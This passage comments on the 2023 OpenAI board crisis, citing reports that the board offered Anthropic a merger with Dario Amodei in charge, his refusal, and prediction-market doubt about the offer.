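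Rivals were also easy to overlook in 2023, because the turmoil was at OpenAI. According to CoinDesk, The Information reported during the crisis that OpenAI's board had offered to merge with Anthropic and put Amodei in charge, and that he had refused. Two weeks later, traders in a prediction market that Astral Codex Ten discussed doubted that the board had tried to arrange a merger. If it did, Amodei's refusal may have mattered more to the frontier than Altman's return, because a merger would have removed one of the few labs able to keep up the pace when another was in trouble.
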